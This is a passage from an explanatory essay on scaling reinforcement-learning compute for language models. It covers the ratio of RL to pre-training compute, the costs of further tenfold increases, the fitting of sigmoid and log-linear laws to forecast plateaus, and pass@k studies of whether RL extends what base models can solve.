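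Epoch AI thinks OpenAI, by contrast, used less total training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which would make GPT-5 the first main GPT model to use less than its predecessor. Until late 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training (everything after pre-training, including RL). Epoch AI estimates that the new methods for reasoning models let developers cut pre-training about tenfold and get the same performance. For example, a developer could cut pre-training from $200 million to $20 million while keeping post-training at $2 million.

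In that example, *r* rises from 0.01 to 0.1 because the base model takes less compute to train, while RL compute stays the same. A rising ratio therefore doesn't always mean that RL has grown. The figures only illustrate the method and don't describe GPT-5.

Scores on Anthropic's capability index give some support to the idea that RL can replace pre-training. GPT-4.5 had a better pre-training loss than o3, but Radar Digital reports that GPT-4.5 scored 137 on the index and o3 scored 149. Some of that difference probably comes from o3's longer reasoning.

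The same trade-off helps explain why companies paused the growth of pre-training. While RL was still a small part of training costs, an extra dollar spent on it improved models more than an extra dollar spent on pre-training. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, who wrote that pre-training was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up to log-linear returns".

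Money was not the only limit on how much RL OpenAI could do. Epoch AI argues that bringing GPT-5's post-training up to the scale of GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments, training tasks and time than OpenAI had, when Anthropic was ahead in coding and customers were waiting for a model called GPT-5. In November 2025, Ord guessed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not yet using quite as much compute for RL as for pre-training, but were probably close.

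The clearest statement from a developer is in *Introducing Composer 1.5*, by Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Cursor trained its coding model Composer 1.5 with 20 times as much RL as Composer 1, on the same base model, and post-training used more compute than pre-training. If the two stages used about equal compute for Composer 1.5, RL compute for Composer 1 was about 5% of pre-training compute, and the twentyfold increase multiplied total training compute by 1.9. Another twentyfold increase would multiply it by 10.5.

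Cursor reports that Composer 1.5 soon passed Composer 1 on an internal test of real coding problems and kept improving as RL continued, with the largest gains on difficult tasks. Outsiders can't run that test. Composer 1.5 writes out its reasoning before acting, which Cursor calls critical to its intelligence, so the gain probably includes some benefit from inference scaling.

Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes new infrastructure that could supply a hundred times as much RL compute for the base model behind SWE-1.5. A version from partway through SWE-1.6's training run scored 11% higher than SWE-1.5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software tasks, so that figure doesn't measure the return on the full hundredfold increase.

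### What Cursor did after parity

For Composer 2, Cursor switched from Composer 1.5's base model to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, and pre-trained it further on code before starting RL. Cursor found that lowering the pre-training loss made the later RL more effective.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes a further round of training on the same Kimi checkpoint, with 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. Digital Applied (2026) reports an estimate by the education company DataCamp that about 85% of the total compute behind Composer 2.5 came from Cursor's own post-training. If that is right, *r* is about 5.7. The figure for RL may be lower, since Cursor's work on the model also included additional pre-training.

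Cursor is now working with SpaceXAI on a much larger model, trained from scratch with ten times the total compute. This makes sense because, at *r* = 5.7, scaling up RL alone by a factor of ten would already multiply total compute by 8.7. Once RL accounts for most of the compute, a company can also train a much better base model with only a little more compute than scaling RL alone would take.

Parity isn't a natural stopping point either. In experiments with a very small model, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share of compute for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew.

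### Did RL catch up with the frontier?

The first half of Epoch AI's forecast, that RL would reach the scale of the whole training budget by about 2026, looks roughly right. By their own accounts, xAI reached parity in mid-2025 and Cursor passed it with Composer 1.5. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the three most important developers, have not published a ratio, so for them we have to rely on outside judgment. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel attributed the major capability gains of the previous months to growth in RL compute. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at Trillium Labs, compared frontier post-training now to pre-training in early 2023, when the cost was putting it out of reach for most researchers.

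RL may also have caught up with a smaller total of training compute than Josh You expected. Anthropic's ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP for most of its 2026 models includes RL, so RL used less than 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in those models even if it made up half of the total. Epoch AI had estimated 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, more speculatively, 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Claude Opus 4, both from the first half of 2025. If those estimates are about right, the compute used to train a typical new Claude model grew slowly or not at all after that.

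The ceiling doesn't cover some models, probably the largest. In a reply to backslashN on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov suspects that Claude Fable and Mythos used more compute, and he assumes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Fable 5. He guesses about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the large pre-training run that Anthropic has postponed until January 2027.

The second half of the forecast was that growth in RL compute would slow. No developer has published the figures to confirm this directly, but the earlier pace could not have continued. Even if o3 used only 10²³ FLOP of RL in April 2025, which is probably too low, tenfold growth every four months would have brought RL to 10²⁸ FLOP by December 2026. That is a hundred times the ceiling for most of the year's Claude models and nearly seven times Nesov's guess for a run that has not begun.

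Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms and not just more compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Josh You had allowed for this possibility. McCandlish also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so its compute totals may be a poor guide to theirs.

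### Ord's "end of the line"

Ord draws a stronger conclusion from the same cost arithmetic. By his estimate, the millionfold increase in RL up to November 2025 had at most doubled the total cost of training, but the next millionfold increase would multiply it by roughly a million. For Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 GPUs, that would mean replacing each GPU with five new data centers the size of the original and then using five years of the world's electricity. He expected another tenfold or hundredfold increase in RL to bring one or two more jumps in reasoning, and thought that would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

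The argument is correct about cost. For a developer at parity, the first of those steps would multiply the training bill by 5.5, and the two together would multiply it by 50. For a developer at *r* = 0.5, which is one reading of "not quite" at parity, the two together would multiply it by 34. So the cheap part of the scale-up was over, or nearly over, when Ord wrote.

An expensive step can still pay for itself. On the o1 and o3 curves, by Ord's figures, ten times as much RL improves performance about as much as using three times as many tokens in every answer. For a model at parity, with $100 million each spent on pre-training and RL, ten times as much RL adds a one-time cost of $900 million. Tripling the tokens adds twice the original cost of running the model for as long as customers use it. RL is therefore cheaper if running the model without either change would cost more than $450 million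 over its lifetime. At *r* = 0.01, with the same spending on pre-training, that threshold was only $4.5 million.

Ord points out that leading developers already spend more on running their models than on training them, so a popular model's running costs could exceed the higher threshold. The next step, from $1 billion of RL to $10 billion, would need running costs above $4.5 billion. That is a lot for one model, but OpenAI's president has said the company will spend $50 billion on compute for all purposes in 2026.

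The calculation applies only where more tokens could have produced the same result. It also assumes the old slopes still hold. A better training recipe would lower both thresholds, and a flattening curve would raise them.

### How fast can the whole budget grow?

After parity, the time until the next tenfold step depends mostly on how quickly the frontier training budget grows. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives the best recent figures. OpenAI's data centers drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Because newer chips do more work per watt, OpenAI's computing power grew faster than its power draw, about fourfold a year, and reached the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips. Epoch AI expected roughly fourfold growth again in 2026 for both OpenAI and Anthropic. The largest training runs had been growing four- to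 fivefold a year, but little data on them is available after early 2025.

The table shows how many months the next tenfold increase in RL would take at different rates of growth. The first two columns of results assume that pre-training stays the same size and all growth goes to RL. The last column assumes that both stages grow together.

| Growth in training compute per year | From *r* = 0.1 | From *r* = 1 | Both stages together |
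|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times, the recent pace of the leading companies | 5 months | 15 months | 20 months |
| 3 times, the growth of the world's AI compute in 2025 | 7 months | 19 months | 25 months |
| 1.3 times, flat spending on chips that improve by 30% a year | 27 months | 78 months | 105 months |

In a little under three years at the recent pace, a developer at parity could take both of the steps Ord expected. That is much slower than the four months between o1 and o3, but scaling would continue.

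A large company could scale up faster by moving chips from other work. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had the equivalent of at least a million H100s at the end of 2025. Running at 30% of their top speed, these could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about four days. But most of the chips are busy serving customers and running experiments. Epoch AI found that at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final training runs accounted for only a minority of the disclosed spending on research compute. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the ceiling for most of the 2026 Claude models, would occupy all of Anthropic's end-2025 chips for one to four months, depending on how efficiently the RL used them. The company could do this, but it would have to give up a great deal of revenue and research.

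RL also needs its own experiments. Epoch AI warned in 2025 that a developer may have to run many trials in parallel to find out which problems and rewards work, and the compute for those trials isn't counted in the final run. If this overhead grows along with the runs, the formula underestimates the compute needed for each step.

The fourfold pace has a limit too. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and their share has been growing. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's supply triples, they will have about 40% of it in two and a half years and about 80% in five. After that, their compute could grow no faster than the supply.

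Companies were on course to spend nearly $1 trillion on AI chips and data centers in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading companies have used up their room to expand, fourfold annual growth in training compute would require more than doubling that spending every year. It considers this feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. If spending stayed level and training compute grew only as chips improved, a developer at parity would need six and a half years to increase its RL compute another tenfold.

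## Can a plateau be predicted before it is reached?

For a leading developer, the next tenfold increase in RL may take more than a year and cost close to a billion dollars, so it would help to know in advance whether scores will still be rising by then. Researchers try to predict this by fitting a formula to the early part of a run and extending the curve, a method they developed for pre-training. They can now forecast the last stretch of a single run quite well. Forecasts from earlier points on the curve are much less reliable, because formulas that predict very different later scores fit the same early results.

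### The sigmoid law and the log-linear law

Khatri and colleagues proposed the sigmoid that later studies take as their starting point. For one model and one set of training problems, the score *R* after an amount *C* of RL compute is

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

Here *R*₀ is the score before RL begins and *A* is the ceiling. *C*mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, so a run with a low *C*mid improves early. The exponent *B* determines how steeply the score rises with compute. Reaching 90% of the total gain takes nine times as much compute as reaching 10% if *B* is 2, but 6,561 times as much if *B* is 0.5.

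The log-linear law is simpler:

R(C) = R₁ + s × log₁₀(C / C₁)

*R*₁ is the score at some reference amount of compute *C*₁, and *s* is the constant slope, so the law has no ceiling.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* derives the slope of a sigmoid as 2.3 × B × (R − R₀) × (A − R) / (A − R₀). The slope is proportional to the gain the model has already made (R − R₀) multiplied by the gain it has left (A − R), so it is greatest halfway up. A low slope can therefore mean either that the training has barely started to work or that little gain is left.

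### A straight stretch that hides the ceiling

Suppose a model starts at *R*₀ = 0.2, meaning it solves 20% of the test problems, and has a ceiling of *A* = 0.8, with *B* = 0.5 and *C*mid = 100 in whatever unit of compute the developer uses. The score is 0.344 at *C* = 10, 0.500 at 100 and 0.656 at 1,000. Both tenfold increases add 0.156, so the three points lie on a straight line when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale. Between the points, the sigmoid differs from the line by at most 0.006, which is less than one question on a 100-question test.

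A developer who extends the line expects scores of 0.812 at 10,000 and 0.968 at 100,000, but the actual scores are 0.745 and 0.782. Multiplying compute by 100 therefore raises the score by 13 points instead of the expected 31.

Fitting a sigmoid instead of the line doesn't solve the problem, because real scores are noisy. For example, a sigmoid with *R*₀ still at 0.2 but a ceiling of 1.0, *B* of 0.4 and *C*mid of 420 passes within 0.013 of all three early points.

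| Compute | Actual curve, ceiling 0.8 | Straight line, no ceiling | Alternative sigmoid, ceiling 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.344 | 0.344 | 0.347 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.488 |
| 1,000 | 0.656 | 0.656 | 0.669 |
| 10,000 | 0.745 | 0.812 | 0.824 |
| 100,000 | 0.782 | 0.968 | 0.919 |

With results only up to 1,000 and an error of about a point in each, the developer has no good way to choose between the three columns. A result at 10,000 would show which is right, since the actual score there is about 7 points below both alternatives, but it requires a run ten times as large.

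*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* had the same difficulty when it applied RL to small language models that solve chess puzzles. Only the smallest of its four model sizes, with 20 million parameters, had runs long enough to determine a ceiling. For the other three, the paper used the log-linear law instead.

The same doubt applies to Meta's log-linear chart for Muse Spark and Amodei's description of Anthropic's RL tasks. A steady slope shows that a run is still improving, but not how much more it will improve before it plateaus.

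### A forecast to 100,000 GPU-hours

Khatri and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta at the time, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study this question. In most of their experiments, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 math problems with checkable answers. Every 100 steps, they tested the model on 1,000 problems held back from the same collection, with 16 attempts at each. The average share of correct attempts is the *R* in their formula.

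They combined the choices that worked best into a recipe called ScaleRL. For their largest run, they fitted the sigmoid to the results up to 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000. The model's scores followed the extended curve closely and levelled off near 0.65, close to the fitted ceiling of 0.645. A second forecast, for Meta's larger Llama 4 Scout model, extended from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours and was also accurate.

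The fitted values show that these runs were already near their plateaus when the forecasts began. In the largest run, *C*mid was 10,909 GPU-hours and *B* was 1.70. With these values, the formula gives 93% of the model's total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000. Scout had made about 90% of its gain when its forecast began. The data already included the bend, so these forecasts predict how a plateau will continue. They would be very useful to a developer deciding whether to double a run, but they are much easier to make than a forecast from the straight part of the curve in the worked example.

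Even at this late stage, the forecast depends on the formula. Pre-training researchers usually fit a power law, which here has the form R = A − D/C^B, with *D* a constant. When Khatri and colleagues fitted one to the same run's results from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, it gave a ceiling of 1.0, a perfect score. When they started the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours, it gave 0.74. The sigmoid gave 0.645 both times. The power law gave the right ceiling only when they fitted it to late results alone, such as those from 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours.

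This is good evidence for the sigmoid on this kind of task. But the power law's error was visible only because training continued until the scores levelled off.

### What moves the ceiling

The ceiling depended on details that seem minor. In the RL setup that Khatri and colleagues used, one group of chips generates the rollouts and another updates the model. The two groups run different software, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. The training algorithm uses the ratio between those probabilities, and small errors in that ratio significantly harm training. When the researchers computed the model's final layer with 32-bit numbers on both groups of chips, the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

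A developer who carefully fitted a curve to the earlier recipe might have predicted its ceiling exactly, but would have been badly wrong to treat 0.52 as the limit of RL on those problems.

The effect also depends on the rest of the recipe. Removing the 32-bit fix from the finished ScaleRL recipe made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, although it worsened Scout's results. Similarly, the choice of loss function, the quantity that the algorithm minimises, raised the ceiling a good deal in the early experiments but hardly at all once the other improvements were in place.

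Most other choices changed only how quickly the model approached its ceiling. These included the order of the problems, penalties for long answers and how rewards were averaged and normalised. The researchers tested this by removing the components of ScaleRL one at a time and training each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. The ceilings all agreed to within about 0.02, the margin of error the researchers estimated from three identical runs.

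Larger changes to the setup had clearer effects, as some of their fitted values show.

| Run | GPU-hours to half of the gain | *B* | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 8 billion parameters | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| The same, with room for answers of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| The same, with more rollouts in each training step | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| The same, trained on mathematics and code, mathematics score | 2,896 | 2.05 | 0.595 |
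| ScaleRL on Llama 4 Scout | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

A method that leads early can fall behind as compute increases. By the formula, after 5,000 GPU-hours the standard run has made 79% of its total gain and the run with longer answers only 18%. Someone comparing them then would probably drop the one that ends up better. Khatri and colleagues therefore recommend looking for a high ceiling first and improving efficiency afterwards. This requires estimating the ceiling, which is the hardest of the numbers to get early.

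At the values of *B* in these runs, going from 10% to 90% of the gain takes roughly 9 to 14 times as much compute. OpenAI's chart for o1, by contrast, rises steadily over a hundredfold increase in compute. OpenAI has disclosed too little to explain the difference, but one possibility is that training on more varied problems spreads the gain over a wider range of compute.

On charts that span several models, a company's best scores could also keep rising in nearly a straight line while every individual run flattens. This could happen if the company changes its recipe, base model and training problems with each generation, because each change moves it from one sigmoid to a higher one. The same pattern complicates forecasts for other technologies. A plateau in one run is therefore much weaker evidence about RL training in general than about that particular combination of recipe, model and problems.

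### Two laws tested on the same runs

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two laws directly in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open-weight base model with 14 billion parameters, on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both laws to the first 200 steps of each run, then continued training to step 350, by which point the runs had used nearly twice as many GPU-hours as at step 200.

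Up to step 200, the two laws fit the data almost equally well. For the average score on five tests, both had an *R*² above 0.99, where 1 means the curve passes through every point. Individual tests were noisier, with *R*² values from about 0.85 to 0.99.

After step 200, the mathematics-only run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mathematics-and-code run flattened, both on average and on several individual tests, so the line increasingly overestimated its scores. Forecasts were good for mathematics tests but less reliable for coding and planning. Adding code problems, which enlarged the training set by about a tenth, changed which law gave the better forecast.

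A steep slope did not prevent a plateau. On the 2024 AIME, the fitted line rose by about 13 points per tenfold increase in compute for the mathematics-only run and by about 22 points for the mathematics-and-code run, but it was the mathematics-and-code run that levelled off. Ord's figures give a slope of 16.5 points for o1, which is between the two.

The fitted ceilings were even less dependable. For the mathematics-only run, the best-fitting ceiling on MATH500, a set of competition problems, was 1.0, the highest value the fitting procedure allowed. On LiveCodeBench, a coding test, the mathematics-and-code run had risen from 29.4% to 36.7% by step 200. Fitting its scores against GPU-hours gives a ceiling of 48.5%, which would mean the model had made less than two fifths of its total gain. Fitting the same scores against training steps gives a ceiling of 38.0%, which would put it at about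 85%. The step-based curve fits more closely, but Cheng and colleagues warn against treating any of these ceilings as a long-run limit.

### Why both laws fit

Cheng and colleagues also offer a theory of why such different formulas agree so well. In their simplified picture, a model first picks a strategy for a problem and then carries it out. Only some strategies are valid, meaning they can lead to the right answer. After an early phase, the model's skill at carrying out a strategy stops changing, and RL only makes it more likely to pick a valid one.

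The probability that the model picks a valid strategy changes slowly at first, while valid strategies are rare and few rollouts earn a reward. It then rises quickly, and slows again once the model nearly always picks a valid strategy, because hardly any rollouts fail and there is little contrast to learn from. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, this probability follows a rough S-curve, and the test score rises with it.

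A short piece of an S-curve is nearly straight, so a line can fit it too. Cheng and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error of both the sigmoid and the linear law. The bound shrinks roughly with the square of how much the probability of picking a valid strategy rises during the fitted stretch, so halving that rise cuts the bound to about a quarter. Neither law is always better. In one of their examples, the probability climbs from 65% to 95%, and the bound is 4.9 points for the sigmoid and 1.75 points for the line.

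The proof assumes a single training problem and a fixed skill at carrying out strategies, which is far from the conditions of a real training run. It is useful mainly because it shows that we should expect a close fit over a modest range under either law, so an *R*² of 0.99 is poor evidence that the curve will continue in the same way.

### Model size and repeated problems

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, got an equally good fit with a third formula. They applied RL to Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using about 50,000 mathematics problems. They modelled the error rate instead of the score. In their formula, the error rate falls by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in compute. If that proportion were a fifth, the error rate would fall from 60% to 48% and then to 38%.

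This formula also had an *R*² above 0.99. It implies steadily shrinking gains, as a sigmoid eventually does, but its only ceiling is a perfect score, so a developer who trusted it would expect RL to solve every problem eventually.

Tan and colleagues fitted the law to the models up to 32 billion parameters and correctly forecast how efficiently the 72-billion-parameter model would learn. Larger models reduced their errors faster for the same increase in compute, but this advantage levelled off as model size increased. The formula for this pattern is *k* = Kmax / (1 + *N*₀/*N*), where *k* is the learning efficiency, *N* is the number of parameters and *N*₀ is the size at which a model reaches half of the maximum efficiency, Kmax.

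Efficiency improved only slightly beyond 32 billion parameters. With small compute budgets, the 32-billion-parameter model did better than the 72-billion-parameter one, because each training step used less compute and it could take more of them. The evidence for levelling off comes mainly from the largest models tested, though, and frontier models are far larger. The same formulas also fitted Meta's Llama 3 models, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama reached only about 50% on the held-out problems, compared with about 59% for the largest Qwen.

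They also tested whether a model can keep learning from the same problems. Holding total training fixed, they replaced a large set of problems with smaller sets that the model saw repeatedly. Up to 25 repetitions did no noticeable harm. At 100, the model began to overfit, learning the particular problems in a way that hurt its performance on new ones.

Studies like these normally reuse training problems. In most of the ScaleRL experiments, one pass through the problems took about 1,500 GPU-hours, so a run of 16,000 GPU-hours involved roughly ten passes. That much repetition is probably safe if the result from the Qwen models carries over. A much longer run on the same problems could flatten because it had used up its data, and on a chart this would look the same as reaching the training method's ceiling.

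### What the test leaves out

The choice of test can also change the shape of a curve. In the chess experiments, the larger models seemed to learn slowly from RL when tested on the easiest puzzles, because they could already solve most of them. The researchers had to measure slopes on harder puzzles to compare the models usefully.

One remedy is to use a measure with no maximum. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) tried this at Google DeepMind with small neural networks that play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. They used a version of Elo, the rating system for chess players. Two networks play the same game levels separately, the higher score on each level counts as a win, and the wins determine the ratings.

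The ratings rose log-linearly with compute, by 241 points per tenfold increase in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. At that rate, a network beats one with a tenth of its compute on about four levels out of five. Zheng and colleagues fitted the line to runs of up to 10¹⁷ FLOP. The predicted win rates were off by about 6 percentage points at 10¹⁸ FLOP and about 11 points too high at 10¹⁹ FLOP. Forecasts based on the average game score were much worse.

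These networks are not language models, and an Elo rating shows which network is ahead but not how much of the game either one has mastered. Progress in Craftax was also uneven. The networks first learned to fight enemies, then largely stopped fighting as they learned to enter a dungeon, which earned more reward. During the switch, a smaller network did better than a larger one. Zheng and colleagues doubt that any single scaling law holds for every RL environment.

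Scores can also look too good when the test resembles the training problems. The ScaleRL forecasts are of scores on held-back problems from the same collection as the training problems. In the largest run, AIME scores rose along with the held-back scores, but in runs with fewer rollouts per step, scores on outside tests stopped improving early while the held-back scores kept rising. In those runs, even an accurate forecast of the held-back score would have been a bad predictor of progress on outside tests.

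The gap is wider between subjects. Tan and colleagues found that RL on mathematics improved results on other mathematics tests, from school exercises to AIME. But it barely helped with code or science questions, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. A curve for one subject therefore does little to predict the others, and the spread of RL to new kinds of work, which Amodei is counting on, needs separate forecasts.

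### Runs that start improving again

Even an actual plateau can be misleading. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps of RL. Continuing with the original recipe of 16 rollouts per problem made the model's mathematics scores worse. When they switched to 512, the scores rose again and kept rising.

Liu and colleagues' explanation is that a small sample misses too many correct choices. Each update also shifts the probability of choices that weren't sampled, and it can accidentally make correct ones less likely. Sampling hundreds of rollouts misses fewer of them. A problem with 512 rollouts needs 32 times as many attempts, yet the new recipe still did better for the same training time, partly because it kept the chips busier. They conclude that some apparent limits of RL come from the design of the algorithm.

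*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL training, recommends treating most plateaus as final. It says that a run that climbs and then levels off at a sensible score has usually reinforced all the success the base model was capable of on that task, and that changing the settings to get more mostly wastes compute. The guide distinguishes such a run from a broken one by the rollouts for each problem. In a broken run, they become all right or all wrong early on, so learning stops. In a run that has reached its ceiling, they are still a mix of right and wrong, but the average score no longer rises.

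This is sensible advice for a developer with one recipe and a small budget. The check can rule out a breakdown, but it can't show whether a better recipe would get more out of the same model. Liu and colleagues, for example, got more by using 512 rollouts. The most that any recipe could gain depends on whether the base model sets a limit that RL cannot pass.

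## Does the pre-trained model limit what reinforcement learning can add?

An attempt earns a reward only if it succeeds, so RL training strengthens solutions the model already produces occasionally. Some researchers conclude that RL only makes a model reliable at things its base model could already do. If they are right, the gains end when the trained model solves in one attempt everything the base model could solve in many. If RL can also create new abilities, scores can keep rising past that point, and a developer has more reason to pay for the next tenfold increase in training compute.

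Researchers study this question with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. They call pass@k at a large *k* the model's coverage. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* in each attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Success rate per attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
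| 10% | 81% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1% | 15% | 92% | over 99% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 23% | 64% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 2.5% | 10% |

Pass@1 and coverage can move in opposite directions. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves the first in 20% of its attempts and the second in 1%. Its pass@1 is 10.5% and its pass@256 is 96%. RL then raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero. Pass@1 rises to 45%, but pass@256 falls to 50% because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

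### Base models with hundreds of attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama with versions trained with RL on school and competition problems. They ran similar comparisons for code and for questions about images.

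The RL models solved more problems than the base models when given one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics and science test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. One RL model led by nearly 30 points at one attempt but lost that lead as the number of attempts grew. As training progressed, the share of problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

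With so many attempts, a model can reach the right number through a wrong argument. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the reasoning on problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the base model solved 25 such problems, 24 of them with at least one sound derivation. On AIME 2024, five of the six clear cases had one. Luck therefore explains little of the base model's coverage, and it can't explain the results for code, where a program must pass tests.

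*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) describes how coverage can stall while accuracy improves. In the paper's experiments, RL raised accuracy on the easier questions but lowered it on the hardest ones, much as in the two-problem example.

Even if the base model's coverage is a hard limit, these RL models were well below it. Yue and colleagues measured six RL algorithms and found a large gap between the RL model's pass@1 and its base model's pass@256 in every case. Closing that gap would be very valuable, because a correct answer among 256 is of little use to someone who can't tell which one it is. The result suggests where RL's useful range might end, but it doesn't show that RL was near that point in 2025.

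The choice of tests weakens the result too. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report in *MATH-Beyond* that existing base models solve nearly every problem in MATH-500 and AIME 2024 within 1,024 attempts. They take this as a sign that the usual RL methods mostly sharpen solutions the model already has. But when a base model can already solve nearly every problem in a test, an RL model has almost no room to show a new ability on it, even if it has one.

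### What the gain consists of

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released RL models with their starting models, all of which already reasoned at length before the RL training. Yang divided each change in pass@1 into three parts. Finishing is the gain from answering before the token limit, and reliability is the gain from answering correctly more often when the model finishes. Reach is the gain on problems the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the starting model's score on problems the RL model always got wrong.

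With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. Raising the limit often had the same effect as RL. Yang selected problems where RL had helped at 4,000 tokens. On these, the starting models' score rose from 44% to 80% when they had 64,000 tokens, compared with 68% for the RL models.

Sixteen of the 20 models were trained under limits that their starting models rarely hit. Reliability on physics problems rose in all sixteen, by about 3 points on average. Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of Yang's four sets of physics and mathematics problems. The RL model alone solved 144 of the physics problems, but only about five of those cases (3.5%) held up when Yang resampled or read the answers.

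Eight failed attempts is a low bar for calling a problem out of reach, so the small figure for reach is fairly strong evidence that RL let these models solve few new problems. But they had less left to discover than most, because their starting models had already learned from the output of stronger reasoning models, which widened the range of problems they could solve before RL began.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model whose pass@1 on 120 AIME problems had risen from 10.0% to 19.3% after RL. They had the base model write new answers and compared the two models' most likely next token at every position. Where the tokens differed, at about 4% of positions, they inserted the RL model's token. This raised the base model's score to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from RL. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the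 RL model's usual first word, produced 35% of the gain alone.

The base model wrote about 96% of the text in those answers, so it already had most of the skill needed to carry out a solution. But it would not have chosen the inserted tokens itself. When Zhang and colleagues inserted the base model's most likely token at the points of disagreement instead, the score reached only 14.7%. They also tried power sampling, which makes a model favor the answers it already considers likely. It helped on the easier MATH-500 but gave no consistent gain on AIME. RL had therefore done more than raise the probability of answers the base model already considered likely.

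The mixture of the two models also solved more problems in 256 attempts than the RL model did, 67.5% against 61.4%. It takes more compute to run because both models have to process every token, but the result shows that a model can keep most of the accuracy from RL while losing less coverage.

### Where coverage grew

The 2025 paper *ProRL* (short for "prolonged reinforcement learning") reports that long training produced strategies the base model did not find even with extensive sampling. According to Khatri and colleagues, the run took about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours on a mix of reasoning tasks, which is a lot for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. NVIDIA's successor, ProRL v2, trained for more than 3,000 steps across five domains, and both pass@1 and pass@k continued to improve.

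Yang included ProRL v2 among the 20 models and found no such expansion in physics, where the whole gain at its training limit came from finishing more answers. The results don't necessarily conflict. NVIDIA also tested the model on code and on Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles, and a base model may have much more left to learn there than in competition mathematics.

Cheng and colleagues found both outcomes with the same training. Their most common result, especially in mathematics, was higher pass@1 with lower pass@1024. But on BoxNet, a Reasoning Gym task that the base model rarely solves, RL on mathematics problems raised the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. After RL on the same problems, Google's Gemma 3 gained coverage on BoxNet, but its pass@1 fell. Adding coding problems to the mathematics problems also reversed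 the direction of Qwen's coverage change on CodeContests, a programming test.

They also compared how Qwen solved 240 questions before and after RL, using a language model to group 16 answers per question by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the RL model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16. One coding question was to find occurrences of one pattern that are close to occurrences of another. All 16 base answers compared the pairs directly, while 11 of the RL answers used binary search.

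A strategy missing from 16 answers may still exist in the base model. If the model uses a strategy 5% of the time, it will be absent from all 16 answers 44% of the time. Cheng and colleagues prove that RL can raise or lower coverage only by changing how often a model picks strategies it already has. If a model picks the only valid strategy once in 10,000 attempts, it will probably fail in all 1,024 attempts. If RL raises that rate to 1%, the model will almost certainly succeed at least once, so coverage grows without a new strategy.

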